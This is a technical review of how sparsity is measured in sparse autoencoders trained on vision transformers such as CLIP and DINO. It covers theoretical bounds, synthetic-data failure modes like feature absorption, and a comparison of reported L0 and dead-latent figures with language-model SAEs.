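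A report on the worked table would list four images with one vector each, a threshold of 0, and five latents, one of them dead. It would give an L0 of 2 for every image and firing rates from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0.25. It would also give mean Vinje–Gallant values, on the scale where 1 means one active entry, of 0.83 over images and 0.67 over the four latents that are not dead.

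## What theory and synthetic data say about sparsity and the mapping to neurons

Papers on SAEs often conflate the claim that each latent stands for one concept with the claim that each latent corresponds to one neuron or a few neurons. Either can be true without the other. A latent could respond only to wheels while its decoder weights spread over all 768 neurons of a vision transformer, or it could copy a single neuron that responds to wheels, faces and printed text.

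Researchers can't settle the concept claim directly by studying trained image models, because nobody knows which concepts a model stores. They therefore rely on proofs and on synthetic activation vectors generated from concepts they choose.

### How many concepts a sparse code can recover

The best case for the concept claim comes from compressed sensing. Klindt and colleagues assume that an activation vector is a linear function of *N* concept strengths, of which at most *K* are nonzero for any one image. The model has *M* neurons, with *M* much smaller than *N*. One can then recover the strengths with high probability if, for some constant *C*,

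$$
M > C\,K\log\!\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)
$$

The bound allows for many concepts because it depends on their number only logarithmically. With *C* = 1 and natural logarithms, a model with 768 neurons could store 24,576 concepts as long as no image contained more than about 150 of them. With a million concepts, the limit per image would fall only to about 80. The true constant may differ from 1, so these figures show how the limit scales, not its exact value.

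The guarantee applies to an ideal procedure that already has the concept directions. Sparse coding has to learn them, alternating between finding a sparse list that reconstructs each sample from the current directions and adjusting the directions to fit the lists. An SAE replaces the search with its one-step encoder, which takes much less computation. Klindt and colleagues point out that such a simple encoder can't achieve optimal recovery. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports that, in a small synthetic case with 16 concepts and 8 neurons, the SAE's decoder columns overlapped more than those from sparse coding, though less so when training kept the columns at unit length.

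The argument also has an earlier gap, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem they use to show that classifiers represent concepts linearly assumes as many neurons as concepts, whereas superposition requires fewer. The argument is therefore at best a plausible chain of results, not a single proof.

### Sparse latents without single concepts

A latent that fires rarely can still be polysemantic. Suppose that cats appear in 1% of images, trucks in a different 1%, and dogs in 2%. A latent that is active for cats and for trucks has a firing rate of 2%, and so does a latent that is active only for dogs. L0 doesn't separate the two cases either, because each of these images activates one latent.

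Training offers some protection against this. Let **c** and **t** be the cat and truck directions, perpendicular and of length 1. The cat-or-truck latent has only one decoder column, so it can't reconstruct both. To do that, the SAE needs extra latents for the differences:

$$
\mathbf{c}=\frac{\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{t}}{2}+\frac{\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{t}}{2},\qquad
\mathbf{t}=\frac{\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{t}}{2}+\frac{\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{c}}{2}
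$$

The reconstruction is now perfect, but each image activates two latents instead of one. With columns of length 1, the activations add up to 1.41 instead of 1, so the L1 penalty is higher too. Pressure towards sparsity favours separate latents for cats and trucks, which is the main intuition behind SAEs.

When concepts are nested, the same sparsity pressure favours an incorrect decomposition. Every golden retriever is a dog, so a model might represent a retriever as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "retriever" direction. If the two are perpendicular and equally strong, the correct decomposition needs two latents with activations of 1 each. A single latent whose column points halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41. This merged solution is sparser by both L0 and L1 and reconstructs the image equally well, but the SAE's "dog" latent then does not activate on retrievers. Researchers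 call this feature absorption.

Trained SAEs may not reach either solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, did 200 training runs on synthetic data with nested concepts. No run recovered the full set of concepts or merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required to count as recovery. The learned codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of nesting, penalty and width, so the others could behave differently.

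Conversely, a latent can be dense and still interpretable. If 80% of the photographs in a dataset show daylight, a perfect daylight latent has a firing rate of 0.8 over images. The mean firing rate is tied to the mean L0, but an individual latent can have a high rate. A researcher who discards all dense latents as uninterpretable would therefore discard the daylight latent.

### Why the neuron claim needs the decoder weights

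Now take a model with two neurons that stores concept A along (1, 1) and concept B along (1, −1). An SAE that has learned both directions gives:

| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latents are as sparse as they can be, and each matches one concept. But each latent uses both neurons, and neuron 1 has the same value for both concepts.

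For any SAE, applying the same rotation to the input activation vectors, encoder directions, decoder columns and offset leaves every latent activation unchanged, because the encoder uses dot products, which rotation preserves. The reconstruction error doesn't change either. But a latent that was aligned with one neuron may now draw on hundreds. No measure computed from the latent activations alone, including population and lifetime sparsity, can therefore test whether latents align with single neurons.

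The decoder weights can. Let *d*₁, *d*₂, … be the weights in one latent's decoder column, with one weight per neuron. The participation ratio of the column is

$$
\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^4}
$$

The ratio is 2²/2 = 2 for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 1 for (1, 0), a latent aligned with one neuron. It uses the same formula as the effective number of active latents, but with squared weights instead of activations, so (3, 1) has a ratio of only 1.22. The column's length and the signs of its weights don't affect the ratio.

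The ratio can be as high as the number of neurons, but a random direction has a ratio of only about a third of that, or about 257 in a model with 768 neurons. Latents with ratios around 250 are therefore not aligned with particular neurons, while a latent with a ratio of 5 is strongly aligned.

A low ratio can also result from differences in scale between neurons. If one neuron varies much more than the others, its weight may dominate many columns. A column with one weight of 30 and 767 weights of 1 has a ratio of only 3.4. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its neuron before computing the ratio corrects for this. Computing the ratio for the encoder weights is also useful, because the encoder determines what activates the latent, while the decoder determines only what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

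Even a ratio of 1 doesn't make the neuron monosemantic. A model could store cats along (1, 0) and trucks along (−1, 0), so that cats raise the first neuron's activation and trucks lower it. Each latent then matches one concept and one neuron, but the neuron represents two concepts.

Alignment with neurons also does not imply sparsity. An SAE with 1,536 latents could copy the positive and negative parts of 768 neurons separately. It would reconstruct every sample perfectly, and every column would have a ratio of 1. But if no neuron is exactly zero, half of the latents would be active on each sample.

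### Overlapping concepts can make a code too sparse

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE can recover known concepts from superposition. In their theory, a matrix turns concept strengths into activation vectors, and the SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no biases or L1 penalty. They argue that the optimal SAE uses the concept directions as weights, and they derive the resulting latents.

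One of their examples has three concepts 120 degrees apart on two neurons, like the earlier toy case of superposition. Each concept then subtracts half its own strength from the other two latents. If the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the values before the ReLU are

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.7-0.25-0.15&=0.3\\
0.5-0.35-0.15&=0\\
0.3-0.35-0.25&=-0.3
\end{aligned}
$$

The SAE outputs (0.3, 0, 0), so L0 is 1 even though three concepts are present. Cui and colleagues call this feature vanishing. In a milder case, which they call shrinking, two concepts with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 lie in opposite directions, and their latents are 0.2 and 0. A third concept, which has its own neuron, keeps its strength of 0.5 and looks like the strongest of the three. In both cases, the code is sparser than the true set of concepts because some concepts have been lost.

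The encoder causes only part of this problem. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the vector alone.

If concepts are so rare that an image almost never contains more than one, they don't interfere with each other and the SAE recovers them exactly. Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally fail unless the true concepts are extremely sparse. Lowering *k* in a TopK SAE doesn't help meet this condition, because it makes the latents sparser without reducing the number of concepts in each image.

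However, their general theorem is too broad. With the three directions above, the supposedly optimal weights leave a squared error of 0.03 on the example. An SAE with four latents could instead reach zero error by copying the positive and negative parts of the two neurons. The concept directions are therefore not always optimal when reconstruction is the only goal and several concepts can occur together. The theorem for extremely sparse concepts doesn't have this problem.

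Cui and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data with 200 concepts, 20 neurons and 200 latents. They varied the probability that a concept was absent and counted how many true concepts activated each latent on average. The count fell clearly as the concepts became rarer, as the theory predicts. But if the count includes any concept that is present while the latent is active, part of the fall is automatic, because a sample contains an average of 100 concepts when each is absent half the time and only two when each is absent 99% of the time.

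Their proposed remedy, which gives more weight in the loss to neurons that appear more monosemantic, provides separate evidence about L0. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised a score for how well a text description predicts a latent's activity by 3.8 percentage points on average, and a test on a small image network also showed a gain. *k* was the same with and without the remedy (32 for the language model and 16 for the image network), so a lower L0 can't explain the improvement.

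### What happens when L0 is wrong

In synthetic data, the true L0, meaning the average number of concepts present per sample, is known. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with an L0 equal to or different from the true L0. The concept directions in their toy data are perpendicular, so superposition does not make the task harder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five concepts in a space of 20 dimensions. Each concept is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. One concept is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE started training at the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part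 of that direction instead.

An example shows why this happens. In a set of 100 images, 20 contain both concepts A and B, 10 contain only A, 10 contain only B, and 60 contain neither. The concepts' directions are perpendicular, each concept has a strength of 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per image. With the correct directions, it misses one concept in each of the 20 images that contain both, for a total squared error of 20. If the two decoder columns are turned 30 degrees towards each other, to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), the error is 0.13 for each image with both concepts and 0.25 for each image with one. Mixing the concepts this way reduces the total error to 7.7, even though it makes each latent less accurate.

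The larger toy experiment has 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions and a reported true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed concepts but many were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected, especially those for frequent concepts. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0.

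When L0 is too low, the correct SAE reconstructs worse than an incorrect one with the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and choosing the one that reconstructs better at a given L0, so in this case they would reject the correct SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. It projects the activation vectors onto each decoder column. If a column represents a single concept, its projection should be near zero on most samples, while a column that mixes concepts also has sizeable projections on samples where its latent should be inactive. The score is the projection at a chosen rank, well below the top few, which they compare across SAEs trained with different L0 values. In the larger toy experiment, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

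They then applied the score to SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. It rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for classifying text at about the same L0. Many published SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. In an SAE with an L0 of 750 on one Gemma layer, some latents appeared to be active too often and others not often enough, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

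They tested no image models, and the value of 200 applies to tokens of text. There is no reason to expect the same number for an image patch or a class token. The mechanism should carry over, though, because concepts in images are also correlated. For example, wheels occur with roads, and beaks with feathers. A lower L0 is therefore not automatically better for images either.

### Recovery on a larger scale

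A correct L0 was enough in these toy experiments, but they contain few concepts and no superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a harder test, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Concept frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve from 40% of samples down to 0.05%, and the true L0 is 34. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to a hierarchy in which a child concept can occur only with its parent, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. The remaining structure comes from weak correlations between concepts.

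They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples at L0 values from 15 to 45. For each latent, they found the true concept with the closest direction and measured how well the latent detected that concept. Precision is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's samples on which the latent is active. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

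Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the input on its own, had the best mean F1, about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so most of the information was in the activation vectors, but the SAEs didn't fully extract it. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, and no value of L0 gave near-perfect latents.

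This trade-off also shows what a firing rate can and can't reveal. If a concept occurs at rate *p*, and a latent detects it with precision *P* and recall *R*, then counting the correct detections in two ways gives the latent's firing rate:

$$
f=p\,\frac{R}{P}
$$

A latent's firing rate equals a concept's frequency whenever its precision and recall for that concept are equal, even if both are low. For a concept that occurs in 1% of images, a latent with a precision and recall of 0.5 is active on 1% of images, just as a perfect latent would be. A firing rate far from the concept's frequency therefore indicates a mismatch, but a latent with a matching rate may still detect the concept poorly.

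The benchmark also suggests that better encoders may not close the gap to sparse coding. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five SAE types but learned poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the concept directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its latents got worse, because the more flexible encoder was exploiting the overlaps.

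*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more severe failure on synthetic data with 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the true number of concepts and the true sparsity. Three of the four SAE types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings.

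The compressed-sensing bound helps to compare these tests. The last column but one below gives *K* ln(*N*/*K*), using the true L0 for *K*, which should be comfortably smaller than the number of dimensions:

| Test | Concepts | Dimensions | True L0 | *K* ln(*N*/*K*) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse but Wrong, small | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 | Complete at the true L0 |
| Sparse but Wrong, larger | 50 | 100 | 11 | 17 | Complete at the true L0 |
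| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | Best mean F1 about 0.88 |
| Sanity Checks | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | Almost none, with one exception |

The test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is at the bound, so even an ideal method might struggle there, although the TopK result shows that recovery is possible in at least one setting. SynthSAEBench is much further inside the bound, which makes its imperfect scores more informative about SAEs. However, its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are concepts, which encourages latents to mix concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they believe that SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than there are true concepts.

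All these data are linear by construction, and the benchmark's settings for correlation and hierarchy are guesses about real models, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on images. Failure is harder to dismiss because the data satisfy the main assumption that SAEs make.

### Each type of SAE presumes a geometry

Real concepts may not be single directions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study what each encoder requires of the data by examining the region of activation space where a latent is active. They examine this region because a latent can match a concept exactly only if the region fits around the concept's samples.

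A ReLU latent is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, and so is a latent in JumpReLU, a variant in which an activation must exceed a learned threshold. Both types can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its activation is among the K largest, which produces more flexible regions that depend mainly on angle. But because every sample has the same L0, TopK builds in the assumption that all concepts need equally many latents.

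Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters of synthetic points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both.

Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with internal variation along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded that cluster's number of directions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters. Each sample belongs to exactly one concept, yet a good reconstruction may need six active latents or more than a hundred. Population sparsity, measured as L0, therefore counts the latents needed to describe a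 sample, which is not necessarily the number of concepts in it.

They also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. It measures the distance from a sample to each latent's learned point, then converts the distances into non-negative activations that add up to 1, most of them zero. L0 can vary from sample to sample. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster, and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

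For the test on a real image model, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes with about 1,500 images each. They used all 261 vectors per image: the patches, the class token and a few extra vectors called registers. Each SAE had 200 latents, and the concepts were the ten classes. SpaDE had the most monosemantic latents for every class, with a perfect F1 for a few of them, including tench (a fish) and French horn. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU latents varied between classes, which they take as a sign that some classes are easier than others to separate with a flat boundary.

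With ten classes of equal size, a latent with a perfect F1 for one class must be active on exactly 10% of the samples. In a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents and an average L0 of 32, that is about 77 times as often as the average latent. A researcher might well discard it as dense, even though it detects its class perfectly.

The DINOv2 test is narrow. Its SAEs have 200 latents, fewer than the model has neurons, whereas SAEs usually have more. The ten classes are also mutually exclusive, while most concepts in a photograph occur together, a limitation Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Since they designed SpaDE around the properties they were testing, its advantage might be smaller on other kinds of concepts. The differences between the established SAE types still matter when comparing sparsity figures, because two SAEs trained on the same images with the same average L0 may have learned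 different concepts.

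## What trained image-model autoencoders show when measured

Nobody knows the true concepts or L0 of a trained image model, so researchers can only measure how many of an SAE's latents are active on one vector, how often each latent fires, and how many never fire. Few studies report all three measurements, and the published figures come from different image models, layers and kinds of sample.

### Early autoencoders on whole images

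In 2024, Hugo Fry trained an early SAE for images on the class token of a Large-size CLIP model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a baseline and lists its L0 as 26. The paper's own run with the same settings gave an L0 of 29 out of 65,536 latents, an active fraction of 0.045%.

Changing one setting at a time shows how much of this sparsity comes from training choices. Removing the L1 penalty raised L0 from 29 to 17,571, more than a quarter of all latents, while making the penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 5.6. The number of latents mattered much less. Halving it gave an L0 of 36, and doubling it gave 28. Switching off ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents, lowered L0 to 19.

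Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained a much wider SAE, with 163,840 latents, on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each embedding is the single vector of 1,280 numbers that CLIP outputs for an image. The SAE's reconstructions explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings. About 58,000 latents were active on at least one image, and the other 105,000 or so (64%) were dead. Daujotas suspected that so many were dead because the SAE had too little training for its number of latents. The paper does not report L0.

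*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source toolkit for studying image and video models, gives an L0 of 122,631 per class token for Daujotas's SAE. That can't be right for the SAE as Daujotas measured it. No image can activate more latents than are alive, so L0 on Daujotas's images could not have exceeded 58,000. Joseph and colleagues may have used different weights or scaled the inputs differently, but they don't describe how they obtained the number.

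### Class tokens and patches

Lim and colleagues' main SAE, PatchSAE, takes every token of an image, which means 196 patches and the class token. It has 49,152 latents and was trained on layer 11 of CLIP B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, using 2.6 million ImageNet samples. PatchSAE had an L0 of 149, compared with 25 for an SAE trained only on class tokens with the same layer, width and L1 penalty.

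Patches may need more latents, but vector length could also contribute to this sixfold difference. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length and the L1 penalty only in proportion to it, so a fixed λ enforces sparsity less strongly on longer vectors. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, credits this point to Georg Lang and uses it to explain why L0 rose with depth in a set of language-model SAEs. It probably applies to CLIP too. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, attribute part of the spread in L0 within an image to some very long patch vectors and a short class token.

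For both SAEs, Lim and colleagues plot each latent's firing rate against its mean activation when active. Both plots have one cluster of rare, weak latents and another of frequent, strong ones, and the frequent cluster is denser when the SAE trains on all tokens. However, they count a latent as firing on an image if it is active on even one of the 197 tokens. With an L0 of 149, the average firing rate is 0.30% over tokens but could be as high as 60% over images. The denser cluster may therefore be largely due to this way of counting.

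L0 also depends on where a patch lies in the image. In the steering study, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents for one pass over ImageNet on CLIP B/32, which has 49 larger patches per image. Patches typically activated 300 to 700 latents, with more in the centre of the image than at the edges, and this pattern persisted to the last layer. They suggest that central patches contain more information, which is plausible because people usually photograph their subject in the middle. Measuring L0 again on shifted images would show whether position itself has an effect. A TopK SAE could not have shown this pattern because its L0 is fixed.

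### The measurements side by side

All the image SAEs in this table were trained on ImageNet. "All tokens" means the patches and the class token together. Ranges cover layers and settings, and a dash marks a figure the study doesn't report. The two papers by Joseph and colleagues appear as "steering" and "Prisma".

| Study | Model and place | Sample | Latents | L0 | Variance explained | Dead latents | Firing rates |
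|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daujotas | CLIP bigG/14, output | Image embedding | 163,840 | – | 88% | 64% | – |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP B/16, layer 11 | Class token | 49,152 | 25 | – | – | Plot, by image |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP B/16, layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 | All tokens | 49,152 | 149–299 | – | – | Plot, by image |
| Joseph and colleagues, steering, L1 | CLIP B/32, MLP outputs, layers 0–5 | All tokens | 49,152 | 57–1,978 | 77–99% | – | – |
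| Joseph and colleagues, steering, TopK | CLIP B/32, layers 1–11 | All tokens | 49,152 | 64 (set) | 68–83% | – | – |
| Joseph and colleagues, Prisma, L1 | CLIP B/32, layers 0–11 | All tokens | 49,152 | 718–2,068 | 91–99% | About 0% | – |
| Joseph and colleagues, Prisma, L1 | CLIP B/32, layers 0–11 | Patches | 49,152 | 89–1,008 | 72–99% | 0–55% | – |
| Joseph and colleagues, Prisma, L1 | CLIP B/32, layers 0–11 | Class token | 49,152 | 314–935 | 65–96% | 0–97% | – |
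| Joseph and colleagues, Prisma, TopK | CLIP B/32, layers 0–11 | Class token | 49,152 | 64 (set) | 84–96% | 1–95% | – |
| Joseph and colleagues, Prisma, L1 | DINO-B, layers 0–11 | All tokens | 49,152 | 507–1,105 | 90–99% | – | – |
| Bloom | GPT-2 Small, layers 0–11 | Text token | 24,576 | 12–71 | 91–99% | 0–20% | Histogram, by token |

Unless the table lists another source, the vectors come from the residual stream, the running sum that each transformer layer adds to. An MLP output is what the MLP, one part of a layer, adds to that sum.

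The last column has the most missing values, so for most of these SAEs we can't tell how evenly activity is spread across the live latents. The variance column matters as much as L0, because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more latents.

### Are image codes denser than language codes?

In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues report that vision SAEs activate far more latents than language SAEs, with about 500 or more per patch in CLIP B/32 compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. Their abstract calls this "lower sparsity" and a section heading calls it higher, but both mean a higher L0. They offer four possible explanations. Images may contain denser information than text, one patch may cover more content than one text token, patches and class tokens may behave differently, and training methods developed for language models may not suit images.

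The number of latents can't explain the gap. The CLIP SAEs have twice as many as the GPT-2 ones, but doubling the number slightly lowered L0 in Lim and colleagues' runs. The extra latents do narrow the gap in the fraction active, which is 1.0% for the CLIP SAEs (500 of 49,152) and 0.05% to 0.29% for the GPT-2 SAEs.

This 1.0% is also the average firing rate of the CLIP latents over tokens. Bloom treats a firing rate above 1% as too dense and expects most latents in a good language SAE to fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. The average latent in a CLIP SAE with an L0 of 500 is at the 1% limit, and with an L0 of 2,068 it fires at about four times that limit. A cut-off for dense latents that works for text would therefore remove a large share of the latents in many image SAEs.

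How closely the SAE must reconstruct its input explains more. The steering study includes four SAEs on the MLP output of CLIP's layer 0 that differ only in λ:

| L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 57 | 89% |
| 85 | 91% |
| 160 | 94% |
| 598 | 99% |

L0 rises tenfold over the last ten percentage points of explained variance. At 91%, L0 is 85, not far above the 54 for Bloom's SAE on layer 10 of GPT-2 at the same percentage. Most of the L1 SAEs in the Prisma paper explain 98% or 99% of the variance in patches, which is part of the reason their L0 is high.

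But layer 0 is a favourable case. An SAE on all tokens of CLIP's residual stream after layer 2 explains 91% of the variance with an L0 of 718, about 13 times the GPT-2 figure. For the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5, L0 is between 593 and 985, with 88% to 91% of the variance explained. The gap with GPT-2 remains about this large when the variance explained is matched.

With an L0 of 54 to 71 active latents, Bloom's SAEs for the last five layers of GPT-2 explain 91% to 93% of the variance. With 64 active latents, the TopK SAEs on CLIP class tokens explain a similar 84% to 96%, but those on all tokens, 98% of which are patches, explain only 68% to 83%. Prisma's claim therefore holds for patches but not clearly for class tokens.

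Even for patches, the size of the gap is uncertain. Variance explained can be high in one model simply because a few easily reconstructed directions account for most of its variance. Training also differed, as Bloom's SAEs were trained on 300 million text tokens, while one pass over ImageNet yields about 65 million vectors from CLIP B/32.

It is also unclear whether an SAE needs to explain 98% of the variance. When Joseph and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with the all-token reconstructions at an L0 of 64, the classification loss stayed at 6.762 in every layer they tested, even though the reconstructions left out 17% to 32% of the variance. This is weak evidence that 64 latents are enough, because 6.762 is already close to 6.908, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also report a loss of 6.908 after setting the activations to zero.

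### The normalised figure

Joseph and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks after normalisation, from 500 latents per patch to 25. CLIP B/32 splits an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, roughly 20 times as many. They divide 500 by 20. The same calculation in terms of totals is

$$
\frac{50\times 500}{1024}\approx 24
$$

The calculation divides all the active entries for one image by the number of tokens in a full GPT-2 input. The result is described as a figure "per patch", but each patch activates about 500 latents. The calculation does show that a whole image has about 25,000 active entries and a full GPT-2 input has between 12,000 and 76,000.

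This comparison of totals is fair, but it depends on the length of the text. A 100-token paragraph uses between 1,200 and 7,400 active entries, so one image uses 3 to 21 times as many. The 1,024-token length is the longest input GPT-2 accepts, not a natural equivalent of a photograph.

The total also counts a latent once for every token on which it is active. In the steering study, the average "image L0" reaches 94,365 for an SAE with 49,152 latents, so it must be a sum over tokens rather than a count of distinct latents. If every patch in an image activates 500 latents, the total is the same whether the patches all use the same 500 or have none in common, even though describing the image takes many more distinct latents in the second case.

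For the class token, they divide the L0 of 122,631 by 256 patches, which gives 479, and then rescale to 1,024 tokens, which gives 120. This step is harder to justify because the SAE receives one vector, and all 122,631 latents would have to be active on it at once, however many patches contributed to it. The starting number also conflicts with Daujotas's count of living latents, so the agreement with language models means little.

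### How the numbers change with depth

For patches, L0 falls in the later layers of CLIP. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs on all tokens, it is 243 at layer 2, 299 at layer 5, 182 at layer 8 and 149 at layer 11. The reconstruction error rises over the same layers, so poorer reconstruction may explain part of the fall. The Prisma SAEs avoid this problem, because from layer 3 on they explain about 98% of the variance with a constant λ. Their L0 peaks at 2,068 in layer 4 and falls to 1,293 in layer 10. In GPT-2, L0 mostly rises with depth.

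Whether the class token's L0 rises or falls with depth depends on the SAE. In the Prisma SAEs trained on all tokens, it is 40 at layer 0, drops to 10 at layer 2 and rises to 1,189 at layer 11. The steering study describes the same development as a transition from sparse to rich around layers 6 and 7. In the SAEs trained only on class tokens, L0 falls from 935 at layer 0 to 386 at layer 11. At layer 0, these SAEs had an L1 penalty 500 times weaker than the all-token ones, so training put almost no pressure on them to use few latents.

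The early sparseness of the class token does not occur in all vision transformers. In the SAEs for DINO, a model trained without captions or labels, the class token has an L0 of 959 at layer 1, compared with an all-token average of 549. From layer 6 on, the two differ by less than 5%.

Counting dead latents makes the class token results clearer. The next table shows the percentage of living latents in the Prisma SAEs for CLIP. The last column is L0 divided by the number of living latents, which is their average firing rate.

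| Layer | Class token, TopK: alive | Patches, L1: alive | Class token, L1: alive | Class token, L1: firing rate of living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | 4% | 44% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% | 3% | 57% |
| 5 | 22% | 100% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 94% | 92% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 11 | 98% | 56% | 100% | 0.8% |

Apart from the TopK figure at layer 0, both kinds of SAE use few latents for class tokens in early layers and nearly all of them in late ones. Joseph and colleagues explain this by the class token building up a representation of the whole image. The vision transformer's design supports this explanation, because the class token starts as the same learned vector for every image and takes in content only through attention, so it still varies little between images after one or two layers. In the TopK SAEs, where L0 is fixed at 64, the variance explained falls from 96% at layer 2 to 84% at layer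 11, which is another sign of this buildup.

The last column shows how dead latents can make a dense code look sparse. At layer 2, the L1 SAE has an L0 of 712 and an active fraction of 1.4%, but only about 1,250 latents are alive, and the average live latent is active on 57% of class tokens. Comparing layers by active fraction alone would miss the change by layer 11, where the fraction is not much lower, at 0.8%, but live latents fire about 70 times less often.

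For patches, Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend, with fewer living latents in deeper layers as information moves to the class token. Their evidence is much weaker here. The share of living latents is 92% at layer 8, 85% at layer 9 and 56% at layer 11, but it is 100% at layer 10 and only 45% at layer 1. λ also varies between these SAEs by a factor of up to 100 million, with by far the strongest penalty at layer 10.

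The SAEs trained on all tokens also count against the trend. Practically all of their latents are alive at every layer, including the last, although 49 of every 50 training vectors are patches. If late-layer patches contained much less information, many of these latents should have died as well. Differences in training therefore seem a more likely cause than a loss of information. The paper also doesn't state how many images it used to decide which latents were dead.

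### Use and meaning

Population and lifetime sparsity show which vectors activate many latents, which latents never activate, and how both change with depth. They can't show what a latent means, because latents that activate equally often can respond to very different things.

Lim and colleagues looked at the images that activate individual latents and measured each latent's label entropy, which is zero if all the images that strongly activate it belong to one class and rises as they spread over more classes. Among the frequent, strong latents, those with low entropy tended to represent something specific, such as a single class, and one with high entropy represented a visual style that many classes share. Another latent responded to the printed word "milk". Many of the rare, weak latents with high entropy had no recognisable meaning, so in this SAE the latents with the sparsest lifetimes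 were often the least interpretable. However, these are impressions from examples, not a systematic count.

The strength of a latent's activations isn't a reliable guide either. Many of the most strongly activating latents in Daujotas's SAE represented image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light. To find out what latents do, which activation counts can't show, Daujotas changed one at a time and generated a picture from the edited embedding. In a random sample of 200, a human judge found that 88% of the pictures clearly showed the intended change. Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 latents in CLIP's last layer in a similar way and found that 1,322 could steer the model's output towards a small set of words.

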